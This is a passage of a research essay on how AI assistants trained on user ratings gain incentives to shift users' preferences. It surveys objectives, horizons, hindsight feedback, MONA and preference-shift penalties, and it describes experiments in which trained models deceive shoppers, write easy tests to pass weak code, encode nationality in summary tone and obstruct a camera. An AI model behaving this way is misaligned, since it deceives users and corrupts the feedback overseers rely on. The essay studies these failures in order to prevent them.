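| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

Before his conversion, Bob wants never to see conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe in them, but afterward he wants always to see them, even if he stops believing.

A policy is *optimal with respect to θ* if it maximizes the expected sum of R_θ over all steps, whatever state the person is actually in. A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal with respect to every reachable θ, meaning every evaluative state that at least one policy has some chance of producing. Bob's case is ambiguous because one version of him wants the system always to act and the other wants it never to act. To call a policy best, someone must first choose a rule for scoring the whole course of events, and that rule determines which version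 of Bob counts.

### What counts as an incentive to influence

Carroll and colleagues measure influence against an *inaction policy*, π_noop, under which the system does nothing at every step. Under inaction, the person's evaluative state still changes in its own way, and the probabilities of the various sequences θ₀, θ₁, … make up the *natural reward evolution*. A policy influences the reward if it changes those probabilities. An objective creates an *incentive for reward influence* if every policy that is optimal under it does so:

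P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π\*) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop) for every optimal π\*.

Carroll and colleagues call their definition broader than those that use causal influence diagrams, and in one respect it is. Suppose the budgeting assistant's reward is the woman's bank balance, and that growing savings always make her more demanding. No path runs from her evaluative state to the reward, so the assistant has no instrumental control incentive on it. Yet every optimal policy changes her standards as a side effect, so under their definition there is an incentive for reward influence. They give a more extreme case, an objective that rewards an agent only for acting at random. If random actions happen to change people, their definition counts that as an incentive for influence too.

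In another respect, their definition is narrower. When the weekly reminders add only 1 point of leniency, the assistant's best policy is to do the work, which leaves the woman's standards where they would have been anyway. The assistant then has no incentive for reward influence, although the instrumental control incentive remains. The diagram-based definition is closer to the idea of user tampering, but the newer one is better for predicting what will happen to users, because a side effect can change them just as much as a deliberate attempt.

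### Judging at the time or afterwards

The *real-time reward* objective scores each step by the person's evaluative state at that step. It maximizes the expected value of R_{θ₀}(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_{θ₁}(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_{θ_{H−1}}(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H). It is appealing because the person who lives through each moment judges how good it is. The *final-reward* objective replaces every θ subscript with θ_H, so the person as she is at the end judges every step, including those before she changed.

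If the system shows Bob conspiracy theories at every step, the real-time reward is −100 for the first step, because original Bob is still the judge, and 100 for each later step. Under final reward, the first step also gets 100. Doing nothing gets 10 per step under both objectives.

| Number of steps | Never shows them | Always shows them, real-time reward | Always shows them, final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
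| 1 | 10 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 300 |

Under real-time reward, then, converting Bob pays once the horizon exceeds two steps, while under final reward it pays with only one.

The real-time result depends on the size of the ratings. If original Bob rated a showing at −1,000, converting him would take 13 steps to increase the total reward. But converted Bob could then raise his own ratings to reduce the number of steps, and original Bob could respond in turn. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting and point out that it never reaches a stable outcome. Adding the ratings also assumes that 100 points from one version of a person are worth the same as 100 from another, which isn't clear. Under final reward, the strength of original Bob's objection makes no difference, because only converted Bob is left to give the final rating.

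A later judgment is closest to the final-reward objective. A user who gives one rating to a whole conversation, or to three months of help, judges the early parts by the standards she has at the end. A thumbs-up after every reply is closer to real-time reward if the developer trains the assistant to maximize total thumbs-ups. These matches are loose and require, for example, that the system's records reveal enough about each user to tell evaluative states apart. Carroll and colleagues think that without such records, a reward model learns an arbitrary blend of many people in many states, which is unlikely to balance them correctly.

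There is a good case for having the user judge afterwards. In March the woman can't know whether she will be able to live with the plan, and by June she has tried it. An assistant that optimized for her real-time judgments would lose reward for every unpleasant evening she spent with the bank statements. Liang and colleagues' simulated shoppers also gave more useful feedback once they had learned how their purchases turned out. But by June she has learned some things and the assistant has changed others, and the final-reward objective gives full credit for both.

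### Influence that no version of the user wants

In the conspiracy example, two versions of a person disagree, but a later judgment can also go wrong when they agree.

Carroll and colleagues give an example in which a person's original self rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while his influenced self rates inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both selves prefer inaction, but the influenced self rates both options higher. Over three steps, leaving the person alone earns 15. Under real-time reward, the system can earn 45 by influencing him twice and then doing nothing. Under final reward, the best plan earns 70 by doing nothing for two steps and influencing him at the last one, just before he judges.

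The budgeting case works in the same way. If a change in leniency shifts the rating of every outcome by the same number of points, the woman's original, more lenient and stricter selves all rank the four ways of acting identically, with teaching her to judge better first and lowering her standards third, so the case isn't normatively ambiguous. The later rating still favours lowering her standards, because using it means comparing marks from a lenient judge with marks from stricter ones.

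This problem is easier to solve than Bob's, at least in principle. If the company could ask the lenient woman to rate both the service she got and the service a harder-working assistant would have given her, she would prefer the second. In practice, she has experienced only the first. Her lower standards also may not simply add points to her ratings. If she comes to want an assistant that leaves her spending alone, as Alice came to want her junk food, she will rank the options differently and the ambiguity will return.

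### Holding to the preferences she started with

An obvious response is to let the original user judge. The *initial-reward* objective scores every step by R_{θ₀}, so changing the user cannot make the judge more lenient. If Bob starts as his original self, an assistant maximizing this objective does not influence him.

If Bob has already been converted when the system starts, it shows him conspiracy theories forever. If he recovered by chance, the system would convert him again, because it judges outcomes by the preferences he had at the start. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. They also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what its user Charlie approves of while he approves of unhealthy patterns of thought. It would keep encouraging those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

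*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes this fault as giving all the weight to a user's past selves and none to her future ones. It suggests that an assistant can avoid some of the lock-in by updating its picture of her values quickly. That should help when her values are changing for her own reasons. It will help less if the assistant has shaped them, because a faster update then picks up the assistant's influence sooner. For example, Bob would tell the developer to carry on if he were asked again after his conversion.

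Initial reward can also lead an assistant to change the preferences that the reward is supposed to respect. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing poetry, but his AI assistant could get him to. Once he lives as a poet, he will hate it. An assistant judged by his initial preferences should talk him into poetry and keep him there, even though he will then rate his life at −10 at every step. The assistant gains nothing from the change in his preferences, which is only a side effect of giving him the life he wanted.

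Carroll and colleagues mark this as undesirable but say that readers may object to their labels. Some readers will, because many people admire those who stick to a vocation that makes them miserable, and an assistant that scored Derek's life by real-time reward would leave him comfortable and unpublished. The example still shows that ignoring changes in a person's preferences isn't enough to prevent those changes.

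### Choosing one version as the right judge

If neither the first nor the last version can be trusted in general, a developer might choose the right one for each case. The *privileged-reward* objective scores everything by a single chosen reward function, R_{θ\*}. This could be the reward function the user has when she is rested, or the one she would have with full information. Some philosophers have proposed an ideal observer who is fully informed, impartial and calm. No real user is in that state, and nobody can reliably infer from her ordinary ratings what she would say if she were. Choosing a good judge also doesn't guarantee that the user will stay as she is. Even if Derek's ambition is the right standard, under this objective the assistant should still turn him into someone who has lost it.

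The mathematical model doesn't determine which version of the user should judge, so someone has to choose. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can do nothing or nudge her to work out. Tired Diana rates doing nothing at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once energized, she rates doing nothing at −100 and a nudge at 100. Bob's case has the same ratings and transitions. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone, but any general rule based only on the mathematics must treat the two cases alike.

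One could object that the model leaves out what matters, such as whether Bob's new beliefs are true. Carroll and colleagues accept that a developer can pick the right judge by hand in cases as simple as these. But they argue that an assistant that talks to people about everything will meet far more cases than anyone can settle in advance, and that the missing information is hard to get from ratings.

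A DR-MDP also cannot directly represent how someone feels about being changed. Alice's first request, that the assistant refuse if she ever asks for junk food, was about her own future preferences. The model can record it only indirectly, as a low rating for serving her a burger in June. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions rate the move from one evaluative state to another, which would at least make it possible to record original Bob's objection.

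Later work has looked for the missing information in how a preference came to change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asks whether an AI system should follow a person's earlier moral preferences, her latest ones, or a combination. It gives the later ones priority if they are the well-formed result of deliberation, but not if she has stopped considering all the information in front of her. If her preferences are still forming, the developer should keep asking. By this standard, the June rating has authority if the woman has thought about her finances, but little if she has got used to not thinking about them. It can be hard to tell from outside which has happened. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) reaches the same problem with AI companions. It asks whether a companion should cater to what its user wants now or challenge her for her longer-term good, and concedes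 that separating legitimate change from undue influence is still hard in practice.

### Being glad afterwards

Philosophers and economists faced a version of this problem before AI assistants existed, in debates about *nudges*. A nudge is a small change in how someone presents a choice, such as putting the fruit before the cake in a cafeteria. Sunstein (2024), who popularized the idea with Richard Thaler, says that a nudge should make people better off as judged by themselves. He treats welfare as the goal and people's own judgments as a good but imperfect test of it. He agrees that it is reasonable to ask whether the judgments that count are the ones people make before the nudge or after it.

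In a 2019 paper described by Carroll and colleagues, L. A. Paul and Sunstein chose to judge a nudge by what the person thinks of it afterwards. The cases of converted Bob and contented Alice both pass that test. But if the nudge itself produced the approval, the approval is poor evidence that the nudge was a good idea.

Approval can be a poor guide even when nobody has manipulated anyone. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, named the inference from "I'll be glad I did it" to "I should do it." *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (Harman, 2015) argues that a woman can rationally decide whether to become a mother by relying on what others say about motherhood. It also considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses, because they are reasonably glad that their children exist but may take this gladness as evidence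 that they chose well. Similarly, a woman who has made peace with her debts may have good reason to be glad of the peace, but it doesn't follow that an assistant served her well by bringing it about.

Her new contentment may still have value. People form *adaptive preferences* by adjusting to what they can get, and philosophers often treat these preferences as bad for the people who have them. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for someone from one point in her life and good for her from another. If an experience has transformed her, getting what she now wants may be better for the person she has become than getting what she used to want. This supports the June user's claim to good treatment from June onwards. A company could accept that claim and still refuse to reward the assistant for having changed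 her, because how to treat her now is a separate question from whether to train the next assistant to change other users in the same way.

A developer could weigh the different versions' judgments against each other instead of choosing one judge. Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, suggests that someone deciding whether to adopt a child should treat himself as a group of selves with different values, including the parent he might become, and decide by a weighted average of what those selves value. If both versions of Bob have fixed weights, whether or not converted Bob ever exists, original Bob needs about 65% of the total weight for the average to favor leaving him alone. Bob's numbers don't determine whether he should have that much. Carroll and colleagues regard Pettigrew's theory as a significant step, but they worry that someone who reset the weights at each decision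 could end up with inconsistent plans. They also doubt that the weights are separate from the values, since original Bob's −100 may already include how little he cares about the happiness of a future conspiracy theorist.

### Requiring every version to agree

Pettigrew later proposed a stricter test for nudges, which is roughly that the person should approve both before and after. Carroll and colleagues extend this to whole policies. Let EU_θ(π) be the total reward that a policy π can expect when R_θ judges every step. The policy is *unambiguously desirable* if

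EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ,

so that no version of the person would have preferred the system to do nothing. Among the policies that pass, their objective picks one that cannot be improved for any version without making it worse for another. It doesn't need to compare points between versions.

This permits some influence. In another of their examples, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career. In the budgeting case, the rule selects teaching the woman to budget if inaction would leave her with a worse outcome.

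For Bob, any chance of showing him a conspiracy theory makes original Bob worse off, so only inaction passes. With the same numbers, the test also rules out ever nudging Diana. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a response that builds on the DR-MDP, says that a test of this kind becomes trivial unless one adds assumptions about how to evaluate changes in preference. Taylor's case shows that this isn't inevitable, but it may be common for chatbots. The test gives a veto to every reachable version of the user, including ones that the chosen policy would never produce, and a persuasive assistant can reach many versions. If it could convince the woman that all saving is foolish, that version of her could veto a savings plan today.

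Asking people before and after they change is also difficult in practice, because the change may be too gradual for anyone to identify the moment to ask. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes a relationship that begins with a smile, then coffee and dinner. No single step is transformative, but decades later the relationship has radically changed the person. Months of conversation with an assistant could change a user in the same way, with each chat too minor to need the user's consent.

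Carroll and colleagues nevertheless remain cautiously optimistic. People generally do an acceptable job of helping friends, pupils and patients whose preferences are changing, without a theory of which self should judge. Societies also hold elections despite impossibility results about combining voters' preferences. An AI assistant might likewise make acceptable trade-offs without an optimal rule.

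This seems right about the help itself, but it is less reassuring about training. A friend who talks someone out of her ambitions doesn't usually get a score for how content she is afterwards, and other friends may notice and object. Training on later ratings pushes an assistant toward whatever raises them. A developer who wants acceptable help would have to define unacceptable influence well enough to penalize it, or keep the assistant's effect on the user out of the training objective.

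## Whether shorter horizons or later ratings remove the incentive

A developer who doesn't want to choose between the March user and the June user might try to remove the incentive by changing the training set-up. Two settings that look promising are the horizon (how many steps of reward count) and the delay between the assistant's action and the user's judgment of it.

The length of the horizon and the delay before a rating are easy to confuse. OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction could have meant adding up a user's ratings over several months, which lengthens the horizon, or asking her once at the end, which lengthens the delay. A chatbot that maximizes a year's worth of thumbs-ups has a long horizon and almost no delay. If it instead learns one reply at a time from a survey three months later, the delay is long but the horizon is only one step.

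### What a longer horizon changes

Researchers disagree about how long the horizon should be. Some recommend myopic systems, others have found incentives to influence people even with a one-step horizon, and a speaker argued for longer horizons in a 2019 talk on YouTube's recommender. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by distinguishing three effects.

A short horizon rules out influence that takes longer than one episode, whether harmful or good. For example, a learner trained on episodes of five chats can't wear down a user's standards if that takes ten chats, but it also can't complete a ten-chat course on household budgeting.

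The horizon also affects whether influencing the user increases the assistant's total reward. An assistant that uses a chat to reassure the user instead of helping with her finances gives up the reward that help would have earned, so the horizon must include enough later ratings to make up for it.

Finally, a short horizon can leave an action's long-term harm out of the reward. If an action will make the user lose trust in the assistant next month, a learner that counts only this week's ratings has no incentive to avoid it.

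These effects can oppose each other. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, influencing a person takes two steps, each with a reward of −10. The person then gives ratings that start at 9 and fall by one each step, whereas leaving the person alone gives a reward of 1 per step.

| Horizon | Influence |
|---|---|
| 1 step | Impossible |
| 2 to 5 steps | Possible, but earns less than leaving him alone |
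| 6 to 15 steps | Earns more than leaving him alone |
| 16 steps or more | Earns less again, because his ratings have fallen too far |

Shortening the horizon from 20 steps to 10 would therefore create an incentive that wasn't there before. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which influence is optimal for every odd horizon and for no even one, though they don't expect this in practice. A more realistic problem is that a system can influence people in several ways at once. With a longer horizon, a recommender may stop misleading people into clicking and start making them addicted.

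### When a lasting gain outweighs any cost

For one class of cases, Carroll and colleagues prove that influence always pays if the horizon is long enough. The class has these conditions:

- There are finitely many states, and nothing happens at random.
- The person has two possible evaluative states, original and influenced, and starts in the original one.
- He becomes influenced only if the system takes a particular action in a state it can reach, and he never changes back.
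- The system maximizes real-time reward, so he judges each step by the standards he has at that step.

Let r̄ be the average reward per step over an unlimited future. Suppose that some policy π earns more on average once the person has changed than any policy that never changes him:

r̄(π, after influence) − max r̄(π′, without influence) > ε, for some ε > 0.

Then, for a sufficiently long horizon H, every optimal policy influences him.

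In the proof, a lasting gain per step eventually outweighs any finite loss. Suppose the system takes k steps to change the person and loses C points doing so. If it then gains ε points per step until the horizon H, its net gain is about ε(H − k) − C, which is positive once H exceeds k + C/ε.

For example, suppose the budgeting user rates her assistant every week. If the assistant does the work, she rates it 6 each week. If it lowers her standards instead, she rates it 4 for the first four weeks and 7 from then on. Compared with doing the work, lowering her standards loses 8 points in the first four weeks and then gains 1 a week, so it yields a higher total only if the horizon is longer than 12 weeks. If the later ratings were 6.1 instead of 7, the horizon would have to be longer than 84 weeks. The theorem guarantees that such a horizon exists, but many users would have cancelled by then.

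Discounting can also remove the incentive, because it makes a permanent gain worth only a finite amount. With the original numbers and a weekly discount factor of 0.9, the assistant would never recover what it lost in the first four weeks.

The theorem requires that the person never changes back, which is a strong condition. Bob recovers as soon as the system stops showing him conspiracy theories, so the theorem doesn't apply to him, yet a horizon of three steps is enough for the system to earn more reward by converting him. The conditions are therefore sufficient for an incentive but not necessary. They also don't distinguish good influence from bad. If a user who learned to budget went on to give higher ratings because her finances kept improving, the same theorem would imply an incentive to teach her.

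### Clickbait and the end of the horizon

The shortest possible horizon is not always the best choice. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender that can offer a reader either sound news or clickbait. Clickbait earns more reward at first, so a recommender with a very short horizon would choose it, even though the reader then becomes disillusioned and engages less with whatever comes next.

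Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trusting reader gives news a reward of 5 and clickbait a reward of 8, but clickbait leaves the reader disillusioned, and a disillusioned reader gives either one 3. With a horizon of one step, the recommender chooses clickbait. With two steps, starting with clickbait earns 8 + 3 = 11, while showing news and then clickbait earns 5 + 8 = 13. The longer horizon makes the recommender protect the reader's trust, at least in the first step. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

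The better two-step plan still ends with clickbait, because no later reward remains to be lost. If "horizon" means the length of an episode, the recommender offers news until the final step and then exploits the reader's trust with clickbait. Similarly, an assistant trained on three-month episodes could learn to behave well for most of the period and badly just before the end. If "horizon" instead means how far ahead the recommender looks each time it chooses, a recommender that always looks two steps ahead will offer news every time, because it makes a new plan before reaching the clickbait step.

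The clickbait case differs from user tampering because the one-step recommender is rewarded for the click, and the reader's disillusionment is a side effect that adds no reward. Under real-time reward, a one-step system can't increase its reward by changing the user, because the person judging each step hasn't yet been changed by it. Myopia therefore removes user tampering in this model, though harmful side effects remain.

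A myopic system also leaves people's existing preferences in place, whether good or bad. It never converts original Bob, but if it starts serving him after his conversion, it keeps showing him conspiracy theories because he now rates them highly. The experiments with population-based training also showed that an outer loop of selection can undo the myopia.

### Why early ratings reward false promises

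One argument for delaying ratings is that a chatbot can raise its immediate ratings by making users too optimistic. A shopper who has just finished a chat about televisions hasn't bought one yet. If she rates the chat by how useful it was, she has to predict how her purchase will turn out, and she bases much of that prediction on what the chatbot has just told her.

Liang and colleagues distinguish two values of a chat. The *foresight value* is the utility the user can expect if her beliefs about the world are true. The *hindsight value* is the utility she can expect according to a separate model of the world. Both use the same fixed preferences. A false promise raises the foresight value by changing her beliefs, but it changes the hindsight value only if it changes her choice.

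Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and letting people act on bad advice could harm them. Liang and colleagues therefore use a language model to simulate the outcome before the simulated shopper judges the advice. With *partial hindsight*, she learns roughly what a real buyer would learn, and with *oracle hindsight*, she learns everything.

Besides the shopping task, the experiments include one about choosing a restaurant and one about choosing an online course. Each option has a price and eight features. A feature can be good, bad or unspecified, so the chatbot sometimes has to say that the information is missing. The user's true utility is 0 if she chooses nothing and −1 if her choice lacks the feature she needs. If her choice has that feature, her utility is the price of the cheapest option with the feature divided by the price she paid.

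The table shows the shopping results for one small model, Llama-2-7B. Ratings run from −1 to 1.

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Training on immediate feedback produced nearly perfect ratings but worse results than buying nothing. In one example, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three options had it. The chatbot claimed that two of them did. After training with hindsight, it said that none did. The restaurant and course tasks followed the same pattern with a newer model, Llama-3-8B.

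The simulator doesn't have to be very good. When Liang and colleagues replaced the large model that supplied the outcomes with Llama-2-7B itself, PPO training still produced a positive utility of 0.12. They explain that the simulator's mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot tells the shopper, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting its advice to fit them.

### How people rated the advice after learning the outcome

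Liang and colleagues then tested two trained versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people recruited online. Each participant received a shopping requirement, such as 8K resolution, and asked one of the chatbots about the products. Participants decided whether to buy something and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could then keep the product or return it, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

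| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted buying | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots' first ratings were almost the same, so a company relying on them could not have told which chatbot was better, but the difference was obvious in the second ratings.

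This is good evidence that people give misleading ratings when they don't yet know the outcome, but much weaker evidence about whether a delay would change their standards. The researchers gave participants their requirements, and participants finished in one session, so the chatbot had little chance to change what they wanted. The training feedback also came from simulated shoppers, and people only tested the finished chatbots.

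People who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating. If a chatbot had talked someone out of a good television, she would not have found out. Real delays have the same problem, because waiting corrects a user's mistakes only about outcomes she observes. The budgeting user will eventually see her bank balance, but she may never hear about the cheaper loan that her assistant failed to mention.

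### What the proof about hindsight assumes

Liang and colleagues also prove that judgments become more accurate as people see more of what follows. Suppose someone compares two services after observing N steps of their consequences. She has ignored only what happens after that, and discounting makes those later rewards count for less. If each reward lies between r_min and r_max, then leaving out the later ones changes the difference in value between the services by at most

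γ^(N+1) (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 points when N = 0, about 3.1 when N = 10 and less than 0.05 when N = 50. The proof also assumes that people are *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that the more valuable one option is than another, the more likely they are to choose it. Under this assumption, as N grows, the probability that a person picks a given service approaches what it would be if she could see the whole future.

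The proof assumes that her preferences stay fixed, and user tampering violates this assumption. If an assistant can change her preferences during those N steps, a larger N still reduces the error from unseen outcomes, but it may increase the error from her judging by changed preferences. The proof gives no reason to think that the total error shrinks.

### How long to wait

In the budgeting table, glossing over her problems gets the highest immediate rating, 8, and lowering her standards gets the highest rating after three months, 7. Teaching her to judge better has the best outcome by her original standards, but it doesn't get the highest rating at either time.

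A rating in between might work better. Suppose she has seen the full outcome after one month and her leniency changes at a steady rate over three months. Each month, lowering her standards then adds 1 point of leniency, while teaching her removes two-thirds of a point.

| What the assistant does | End of first chat | One month | Two months | Three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the work | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
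| Glosses over problems | 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Lowers her standards | 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Teaches her to judge better | 4 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 5 |

If the user gives her rating after one month, teaching her scores highest. After two months, doing the work ties with lowering her standards, and after three months, lowering her standards scores highest. The best time to ask for her rating is after she has learned the outcome and before her standards have changed much.

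That time may not exist, because debts take years to clear and her standards could change a good deal in the meantime. The company would also need to know how fast both processes go, and it can't learn that from its ratings alone. A short delay probably captures most of the benefit for a television, which the buyer can check on the day it arrives. I expect a much worse trade-off for financial advice, therapy or companionship, because people learn the outcome slowly and talk to the assistant throughout.

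Simulated hindsight avoids part of this problem because the user can judge a predicted outcome without waiting for the real one. In March, a company could show the user a forecast of her June bank balance and ask for her rating while she still has her March standards. The assistant could still sway her during the chat, but it would have minutes to do so instead of months. But she can't learn from a forecast what living on the budget will be like, which is one of the main reasons to ask her in June.

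### Why a one-step learner can still gain from changing her

A developer can't use later ratings to expose false promises and also rely on a one-step horizon to prevent tampering, because the delay restores the incentive to tamper that the short horizon removed.

Myopia removes the incentive to influence users for the sake of later rewards. If the user rates each reply immediately and training counts only that rating, a reply that makes her more lenient next month earns no extra reward. But if she rates the reply a month later, her standards at that time help determine its reward. Even a myopic assistant can then gain from changing her standards, because the change affects the reward for the current reply.

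| What training counts for each reply | She rates it at once | She rates it three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Only the rating of that reply | Making her more lenient later earns nothing | Making her more lenient by June raises this rating |
| The ratings of later replies too | Making her more lenient raises the later ratings | Both this rating and the later ones rise |

In a causal influence diagram, a one-step horizon removes every path from the assistant's reply to future rewards. A delayed rating adds a path by which the reply can affect its own reward, through the user's state of mind when she later judges it. Shortening the horizon does not remove this path.

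Ordinary chatbot training already involves a less extreme version of this. Carroll and colleagues list RLHF for language models as similar to both the myopic objective and the final-reward objective, because training optimizes a single response that may sway the annotator before the annotator rates it.

The incentive may still be hard to learn from. Suppose a reminder that nobody saves adds 0.2 points to a June rating, and ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points. By a common statistical rule of thumb, detecting the effect reliably would take about 1,600 users who saw the reminder and 1,600 who didn't. Getting that many ratings would be difficult for a small company but easy for one with millions of users.

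### Replacing the outcome with a forecast

*MONA* takes the opposite approach to hindsight feedback. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The learner looks only one step ahead, and an overseer who can think further ahead judges whether each step is a good idea. The agent maximizes

r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a),

where r^I is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer must make this estimate without observing what the action leads to. A rating three months later would break that rule.

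MONA targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns undeserved reward through several steps that wouldn't work individually. The researchers tested it in three settings, giving ordinary agents and MONA agents the same rewards.

In the first experiment, a language model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code that has to pass them. An evaluator checks whether the tests are correct, but not whether they cover the whole problem. The ordinary agent learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass, and then to write poor code. The MONA agent received less measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

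In the second, a language model summarizes a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decides whether to approve the loan from the summary alone. The researchers made nationality predict the rewarded decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary, describing a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion. The MONA agent did about as well as possible without using nationality, and its decisions stayed much the same when the researchers changed the nationality on the application.

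The third setting is a small grid in which an agent should push one block into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects the block going in. An agent with a long horizon learned to obstruct the camera with one block and then collect the reward for both, while the MONA agent pushed in a single block. When the overseer's estimates were made less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but some horizons still gave good results without the cheating.

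The loan experiment most closely resembles user tampering, because its first step changes how a later judge sees the facts. It also tests delayed feedback. One variation replaced the overseer's forecast with an observed result. A frozen copy of the model read the summary and made the loan decision, and the reward for the summary depended on how that decision turned out. The agent still optimized only one step, but it again learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the summary's tone. The one-step horizon no longer prevented this because the reward for that step now included a later result.

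### What the forecast costs

An agent that learns only from forecasts can't discover a good strategy that its overseer doesn't recognize as good. The researchers' example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later called it brilliant, so an overseer would probably have rejected it. In theory, a MONA agent with a perfect overseer can find the best policy, and one whose overseer accurately values an expert's policy does at least as well as the expert. Real overseers will make mistakes, and a budgeting assistant trained this way would learn them.

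The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems because they think developers can still detect and correct most reward hacking. They also accept that MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacking, such as a flattering reply. Hindsight feedback is meant to fix that kind of problem, but they argue that it invites multi-step hacking and would be a riskier choice for future systems that are much more capable than people.

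For today's assistants, ratings given in hindsight are probably the better choice where people can check the outcome quickly, because misleading users is a better-documented problem than tampering with them. This could change as assistants remember more about their users and talk to them for longer.

### When the overseer is the user

How well MONA protects against user tampering depends on who the overseer is. Suppose the budgeting user approves or rejects each reply herself, according to how much she thinks it will help. The assistant can't increase its reward for a reply by making her more lenient towards later ones, but it can by misleading her about the value of the current one. It would therefore learn to gloss over problems, as it would with any immediate rating. *MONA* accepts that the agent keeps an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval.

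The user also judges replies differently in June than she did in March. If months of chats have lowered her standards as a side effect, she'll approve of less helpful replies, and training will then favour those replies even though no earlier reply was rewarded for changing her standards.

An independent financial adviser would be a safer overseer than the user. He would read the assistant's replies without having spent three months getting advice from it, and he could check its claims against the user's accounts. His standards could still drift if he read thousands of persuasive replies, but the company could replace him or compare his judgments with a new adviser's.

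The company would also have to ask the adviser the right question. If it asked how highly the user will rate the assistant in June, an accurate adviser would notice that the weekly reminders will make her more lenient and would approve of them. The researchers describe a similar danger in the loan task. If the overseer relied on a prediction market, traders might spot the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward without mentioning that the agent had cheated. The adviser would instead need to forecast how the user's finances will turn out and value the result by standards that the assistant can't change, which someone would still have to choose.

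## Penalties for shifting what users prefer

A developer could also keep the same reward, horizon and rating time, and add a penalty for changing users' preferences. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) showed how to do this for a recommender in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They learn from past behaviour how users' preferences change, simulate how a new recommender would shift them, and compare those shifts with ones they consider safe. They then train the recommender to keep its shifts close to the safe ones. A company could also use the comparison alone as a check before release.

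### Learning how preferences move

At each time t, the recommender shows the user a *slate* s_t, which is a list of items, and she picks one, x_t. Each item is a vector of features, and a vector u_t of the same length represents her preferences. The value of her engagement with the item is

r̂_t(u_t) = u_tᵀ x_t,

which is high when the item has the features she likes. The platform sees the slates and the choices, but not u_t.

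The researchers train a neural network to predict the user's next choice from her earlier slates and choices. The network first gives a probability distribution over her present preferences. A fixed formula, the *choice model*, then converts preferences into choices:

P(next choice) = Σ_u P(next choice | u, next slate) · P(u | earlier slates and choices).

In the choice model, a user picks item x with probability proportional to its share of the slate times e^(β xᵀu), where β measures how consistently she picks what she likes. If the predicted choices match her real ones, the distribution over u hopefully describes what she prefers.

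To simulate how a new recommender would affect a user, the researchers start from her history, let the recommender choose a slate, and draw her choice from the network's prediction. They add the slate and the choice to the history and repeat. The average over many runs shows how her preferences would probably change. Earlier recommenders may already have changed the preferences of the people in the logs, so the researchers also train networks to estimate a user's original preferences from her later choices, and to predict how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender.

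### Safe shifts and the penalty

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues choose some preference changes that they somewhat trust, called safe shifts, and flag anything far from them, instead of defining a harmful change. The crudest safe shift is no change, so the user keeps her initial preferences, u_0. But people's tastes change anyway, so the researchers also use the *natural preference shift*, the way her preferences would have changed without the system. Ideally, this would mean the preferences of someone who could access and take in all content. Since no such person exists, they substitute a user who gets random recommendations.

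The distance between the preferences a policy π produces and the safe ones is

D(u^π, u^safe) = Σ_t E[(x_t^π)ᵀ u_t^π − (x_t^π)ᵀ u_t^safe].

D is the total value she now places on the items she picked under π, minus the total value someone with the safe preferences would place on them. If a recommender gave her a taste for conspiracy videos and then supplied them, D would be large, because her earlier self would have got little from them.

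The penalized objective is total engagement minus two such distances:

Σ_t E[r̂_t(u_t^π)] − ν₁ D(u^π, u_0) − ν₂ D(u^π, u^rnd),

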